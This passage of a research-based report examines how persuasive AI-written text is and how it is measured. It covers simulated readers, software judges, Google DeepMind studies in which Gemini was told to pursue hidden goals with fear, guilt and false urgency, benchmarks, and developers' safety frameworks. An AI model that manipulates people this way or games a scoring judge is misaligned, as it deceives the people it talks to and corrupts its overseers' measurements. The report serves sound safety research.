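*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) takes a similar view, predicting that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce. But it expects AI to make more difference to actors with few resources, and in cases where governments can build their preferred stories into the technology. The Iranian campaign may be an example of AI helping an actor with few resources. Linvill told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled much more to produce writing that legitimate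 outlets would publish.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which step was holding propagandists back. A language model removes an obstacle for an operation that couldn't write convincing English, but it mostly just produces more text for one that already has 29 websites nobody mentions. The evidence from recent campaigns favours the sceptics on national politics, where thousands of professional outlets compete for the same readers and the successful stories depended on influencers or existing news sites.

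There is less reason to be reassured about a town like Eastbrook, which has one news site and two or three local stories a day. An op-ed there has little competition for attention and might reach most of the people who follow the council. Small effects can also decide close contests, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If 6,000 people voted in a referendum on the lease and a false claim switched 0.2% of the votes, 12 people would change sides and the margin would move by 24 votes.

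An article's claims may also reach people who never open it. Velez and colleagues mention a growing concern that political actors will try to influence the sources chatbots draw on. A resident could then ask a chatbot about the lease and receive the campaign's false claim. Direct readers are easier to count, because the news site already has figures on how many people opened the article and how long they stayed. A researcher could use these figures to replace the first two invented shares in the Eastbrook table.

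## Can software replace human readers in these tests?

The news site's figures would show the Eastbrook campaign how many people opened its op-ed, but not whether the op-ed changed their minds. To learn that, the campaign needs new test readers for every draft. Finding out which of two good articles is more persuasive can take more than 9,000 readers per article. Companies that develop language models have a further problem, because the models change faster than researchers can test them. When Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in August 2025, they used the most advanced models available. By November they were running a second experiment because newer models had come out, and another model came out before the end of that month.

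A program that predicted readers' reactions would take minutes instead of the weeks needed for a test with human readers. Researchers have built programs that score a text's persuasiveness, simulate a reader, or count the persuasive techniques in a text.

### Scoring a text

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, started with short texts that already tried to influence someone, such as news excerpts, clickbait and appeals for donations. Language models rewrote each text to sound more or less persuasive at about the same length. For each of 2,697 pairs, three people with humanities degrees chose the version with more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. The researchers converted these ratings to numbers from −3 to 3 and averaged them. If two people find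 a rewrite moderately more persuasive (2) and one finds it heavily so (3), it scores 2.33. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict this average from the two texts.

The human readers agreed fairly well with one another (0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The program's scores correlated with theirs at 0.845 on pairs it had not seen in training. The difference in length between the two texts correlated at 0.388 on its own.

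The high correlation shows that software can recognise a persuasive style, but Pauli and colleagues say they did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. When they told Llama 3 to act as a tabloid journalist, even its neutral paraphrases tended to score as more persuasive than the originals. The program would presumably score "Your child's next glass could be poison" above "Inspectors found lead in three of forty homes", regardless of which sentence turned more residents against the lease. Even a program that perfectly reproduced people's ratings of persuasiveness would be a poor guide to which message works, because the ratings themselves are a poor guide.

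A language model can also compare two arguments and pick the stronger one. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model agreed with the majority of people on 72% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other on only 56%. This 16-point gap overstates the model's advantage, because a majority vote varies less than one person's opinion. On average, about 65% of people sided with the majority, so the model agreed with the majority about seven points more often than a typical person did.

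*Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Psychological Depth Scale for stories. Five students rated 97 stories, from a collection averaging about 450 words, for authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, with an agreement of 0.72. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the stories as several different kinds of reader. Its ratings correlated with the students' at 0.51 on average, so its ranking accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in theirs. Llama 3 did better on empathy, at 0.68.

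GPT-4o's imaginary readers agreed with one another at 0.92, far more than the students did, so adding more of them would mostly repeat the same opinion. Another limitation is that the scale measures what a story is like to read. Nora's story could score highly on all five qualities without changing its readers' views on the waterworks.

### Asking a model to play the reader

A simulated reader is a language model that answers the questions a real reader would be asked. The Eastbrook campaign could tell a model that it is a retired teacher who slightly favours the lease, ask it to rate the lease from 0 to 100, show it the article and ask again. The campaign could repeat this with several hundred invented residents, giving half of them an article about library hours instead, and compare the two groups to estimate a simulated persuasive effect.

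*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists ways researchers have checked such simulations. Some compare the average or spread of simulated answers with those of real people, and others correlate simulated treatment effects with real ones. For persuasion, comparing effects matters most, because a simulation could reproduce exactly how many residents oppose the lease beforehand and still be wrong about which article changes their minds.

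*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested simulated readers on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. The test used 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models each played the poster, read one reply at a time and said whether it changed their view. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, and the models' answers matched the real poster's 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

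The models also differed widely in how easily they gave way. The shares below follow from the error rates that the researchers report.

| Who judged the replies | Share of replies judged to have changed the poster's view |
|---|---|
| The real posters | 50% |
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, predicting the poster's reaction as an observer | 20.4% |

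Changing Gemini's role from poster to observer moved its answer by 59 points, although the replies were the same. A campaign that got a large simulated effect would need to check how much of it came from the wording of its instruction. Averaging over several models would not help much, because their answers agreed with one another considerably more than with people's.

This test was hard because the models had to predict one author's reaction from a single post, and another person might not have done much better. A simulation that often fails on individuals could still rank articles correctly by their average effect if its mistakes cancelled out. But some of these mistakes followed a pattern. Replies that brought in new material and used confident language persuaded people more often, whereas the models' predictions favored replies that stayed close to the original post and did not depend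 on confidence.

Emotional appeals also seemed to work less well on the models than on people. Purely emotional replies succeeded with 42% of real posters and 24% of simulated ones, but there were only about 60 such replies, so the true figure for people could be from about 29% to 54%. If the gap is real, a simulated reader would be a bad choice for testing Nora's story against a page of statistics.

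A simulated reader can also report its reactions as it reads, which would suit long texts. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, had a model read stories and comedy routines in segments and rate the suspense or humour of each from 0 to 100. They used a model because people disagreed so much that comparing the finished stories directly would have required very many readers. As a check, ten people rated some of the same material. When two of the model's scores differed by less than 10 points, it was hard to tell whether people's reactions differed at all. The effects of short articles on policy opinions are mostly smaller than 10 points, so a simulated reader of op-eds would need to be more precise.

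### Length and polish

Some models are easily persuaded by the sheer amount of text. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model switched to a different answer after another model sent it an argument for that answer. The study also varied what came with the argument. In the table, "reasoning" means the working that some models write out before they answer.

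| Sent with the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced 82% of the gain that real reasoning did, and repetition produced more than either. Content still mattered, since reasoning from a different model, which might contradict the argument, did worse than sending nothing. But a judge swayed by padding and repetition could prefer an op-ed that repeats its conclusion six times to a shorter one with better evidence.

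Models may have learned to prefer longer texts from ordinary writing, where a long and careful answer often comes from someone who knows the subject. People sometimes use the same shortcut. On ChangeMyView, longer replies were more likely to change real posters' views, and length was the strongest predictor for both people and models. Preferring a longer text is therefore a mistake only when the extra words add nothing.

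Fluency can mislead a software judge in a similar way. Almost everything a current model writes is fluent, so fluency is a poor guide to which of its articles persuade readers. A judge trained on people's ratings may still score fluent articles higher.

To test whether length affects a software judge's scores, a researcher can give the judge an article and a padded copy that makes the same claims. If the judge scores the copy higher and human readers respond equally to both, its scores partly measure length.

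### Counting manipulative techniques

A program can also count particular techniques in a text instead of predicting its effect. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such counts predict success, in nine studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, so the results come from conversation rather than long-form text.

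Each study randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the first, the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative techniques. In the second, they gave it the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone. The third group, used for comparison, read short cards that also favoured one side.

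Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. The finance participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one, and the health participants chose between two invented food supplements. Everyone then had chances to act, for instance by signing a petition, investing part of a bonus or giving some of it up for a trial of the supplement. The researchers recorded whether people strengthened a view they already leaned towards, switched sides, or acted.

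| Subject | Chats compared with cards | Instructed to manipulate, compared with goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both kinds of chat changed more beliefs and won more support for petitions | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both kinds changed more beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more existing views; no significant difference in crossings or investments |
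| Health | Mixed results for beliefs; no significant effect on actions | Made more people switch supplements |

In the health study, the cards strengthened existing preferences more than the goal-only chat did, though they held only a few static sentences. The cards contained invented reviews from other consumers, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' views in the finance study.

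A language model checked every Gemini reply in the policy chats for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and maligning an out-group. The researchers tested the model against 5,401 labels that crowdworkers, experts and their own team had given to 499 replies. The model found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

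Gemini manipulated more than three times as often, but beliefs and actions did not differ significantly. The policy studies could have missed a small difference. If they included a third of all the participants, each condition had about 1,100 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more in petition signing.

People changed their beliefs less in chats that appealed to fear or guilt, and more in chats that maligned a group or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are correlations. The researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons, and had to revise them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. Gemini may also have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the guilt did not cause the failure to persuade them.

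A technique count is best treated as a measure of an article's process harm, the harm that lies in its method, and can't replace measuring what readers believe afterwards. The line telling Eastbrook parents that staying home means choosing the company over their child would raise the count, but it might put readers off. The paragraph about Millford's water bills could mislead everyone who read it without adding to the count.

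Two findings from the studies are also reasons to be cautious about simulated people. When Gemini talked to simulated participants, the judge found manipulative techniques more often than in the chats with real people, so replacing the people changed the behaviour being tested. Results from India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a simulation that matched American readers might be wrong about Indian ones.

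### A benchmark that uses people

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen and colleagues, relied on human participants and used software only to analyse the transcripts. Its two experiments involved 19,145 Americans and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models argued about the minimum wage or about lower college fees for illegal immigrants.

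On college fees, the chatbots of August 2025 beat a campaign video by about seven percentage points. On the minimum wage, they raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier study and adjusted for differences between the two samples. A chat also takes longer than a video of 30 to 60 seconds, and the experiments did not include a machine-written article, which might have shown how much the conversation itself contributed.

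In November, 6,157 people took part in the second experiment, in which the chatbots argued against each person's view. In a typical chat, the chatbot wrote 757 words. The table shows the increase in the share of people on the chatbot's side, in percentage points.

| Model | Overall | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
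| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude ranked first overall and Grok last, but the gaps between adjacent models are uncertain. On the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise, Claude's six-point lead over Grok was about three times its standard error, while its two-point lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

The instruction mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 lost more than nine points when told to rely on facts, more than the overall gap between Claude and Grok. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern in August, falling from 17.1 to 12.7. If a benchmark tests each model with only one instruction, its rankings may therefore depend as much on the instructions as on the models.

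To find out what the persuasive conversations had in common, the researchers had one model read small batches of them and suggest strategies, then merged the suggestions into a list of ten. Another model rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy. A research assistant also rated 100 of them, and the two sets of ratings correlated positively on all ten, though more weakly on hedging and on framing the conversation as joint problem-solving.

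Calls to action were associated with the largest changes of opinion, with each extra point on the call-to-action rating corresponding to 0.38 points more movement on a five-point scale. Rebutting the person was associated with less movement, and citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. By contrast, in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of factual claims was among the best predictors of persuasion. The two measures differ, since a chatbot can make many claims without naming a source, but a scoring formula based on one set of chats would still have predicted persuasion poorly in the other.

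A chatbot may also suggest signing a petition because the person has just changed their mind, so the persuasion could be causing the call to action. Articles avoid this problem because their words are fixed before anyone reads them. If researchers randomly assigned a few hundred articles to readers and scored each article's features, a link between a feature and opinion change could not result from the text reacting to the reader. The features would still be correlated with each other, as when the articles with the most statistics also have the fewest anecdotes.

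### How good does a judge need to be?

Even a mediocre judge can help a campaign choose among drafts. If the judge's scores correlate at r with the drafts' true effects, picking the draft with the highest score gains, on average,

gain = r × s × m

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and m is how many standard deviations the best draft would typically be above average. For 20 drafts, m is about 1.87. With the 3.42 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for s among short messages, a correlation of 0.5 gains 3.2 points and a correlation of 0.1 gains 0.6. In their conversation experiments, choosing among draft replies in this way did make the chatbots more persuasive.

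A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how much its writing moves readers. A software judge might rank drafts correctly without showing whether the best one moves readers by three points or by fifteen. It might also fail once a model is trained to score well with it. For example, a model trained against a judge that gives repetitive text higher scores would probably learn to repeat itself. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced an early large automated benchmark called PersuasionBench, found that larger models were generally more persuasive but that targeted training greatly improved smaller ones.

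Checking a judge properly also takes many people. Suppose researchers measure the effects of 100 articles with 200 readers each, and readers' answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. Chance adds a variance of 900/200, or 4.5, to the true variance of 11.7 between articles, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the measured effects at only √(11.7/16.2), or 0.85. With 40 readers per article, the maximum correlation falls to 0.58, and a good judge could look mediocre. Using 200 readers per article requires 20,000 readers in total, but researchers could reuse the articles and results to check every later judge until models began to write very differently.

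### What developers and regulators ask for

The trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, graded persuasion from "low" to "critical", alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, and the new version left persuasion out. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society. He found this unconvincing.

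The subject has since returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks listed in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with a Californian law and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The category includes influence operations and election interference. The framework sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing a model beforehand.

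Monitoring can help assess long-form text because investigators can look for a campaign's output online once it appears, whereas a test of the model alone can't show which newspapers will print an article. But monitoring starts only after people have begun to misuse a model, and OpenAI can't monitor models that run on someone else's computers.

The European code is voluntary. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, as the AI Act does. OpenAI evidently believes it can comply without a fixed pre-release test for manipulation.

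Google does set a threshold, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in September 2025. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm could reasonably result. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than material made without generative AI but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it stayed below the level that would trigger a closer look. The framework focuses on outcomes, so a model would not cross the threshold just by using many manipulative techniques.

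In April 2024, Anthropic published work on measuring how persuasive language models are. Akbulut and colleagues cite this work among developers' public documents on manipulation and related subjects.

None of the tests in the OpenAI and Google documents uses an article, a story or a script. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its threshold as covering "direct human-AI interactions", and Akbulut and colleagues say they did not assess models as tools for writing manipulative content for influence campaigns. Google could fill part of this gap without a new kind of study. Its comparison groups already read persuasive cards, so it could add a group that reads an 800-word article by the same model on the same policy. A group the same size as the others would need about 1,100 more people.
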